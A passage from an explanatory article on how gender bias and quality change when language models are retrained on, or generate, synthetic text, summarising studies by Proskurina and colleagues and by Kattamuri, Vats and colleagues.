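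The growth was not steady. In the second row, the gap returned almost to its starting size, but by then the model was no better than guessing on MMLU, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement. In the third row, the gap fell from 17.4 to 14.2 points in one round and rose to 18.3 in the next, so differences of a few points between rounds may mean little. Proskurina and colleagues also used far less human text than a real developer would. They cite other work in which keeping enough human text in the training data prevented or slowed the general decline in quality.

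Bias can also shrink if the starting text is more biased than the model. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues gave Gemma 2, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse" and had it write five new ones from each. They repeated this for three generations without retraining the model, so the study shows what a generated dataset would contain but not what a model would learn from it.

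Kattamuri and colleagues measured the share of instructions that were clearly closer in meaning to typically male or typically female ones. That share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% when they started from the least biased set, and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% when they started from the most biased. They conclude that the text moves towards a level of bias typical of the model, but the two sets were still far apart after three generations. A count of stereotypical pronouns only partly fits this conclusion, because it rose in the least biased set but hardly changed in the most biased one.

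They also tried adding a gender-swapped version of each gendered instruction, such as "male nurse". This lowered a third measure of bias, based on a classifier that predicts gender, by 91% on average. But without the swaps, text from the least biased instructions scored worst on that measure and text from the most biased scored best, so it may not measure stereotyping.

A feedback loop also passes on the effects of post-training, because most generated text on the web probably comes from chatbots that have been through it. Many chatbots now write about women in most jobs, so their stories could raise women's share of future training data without changing how jobs rank by that share. Neither Taori and Hashimoto nor Proskurina and colleagues used text from chatbots, so their retraining experiments can't show whether this is happening.
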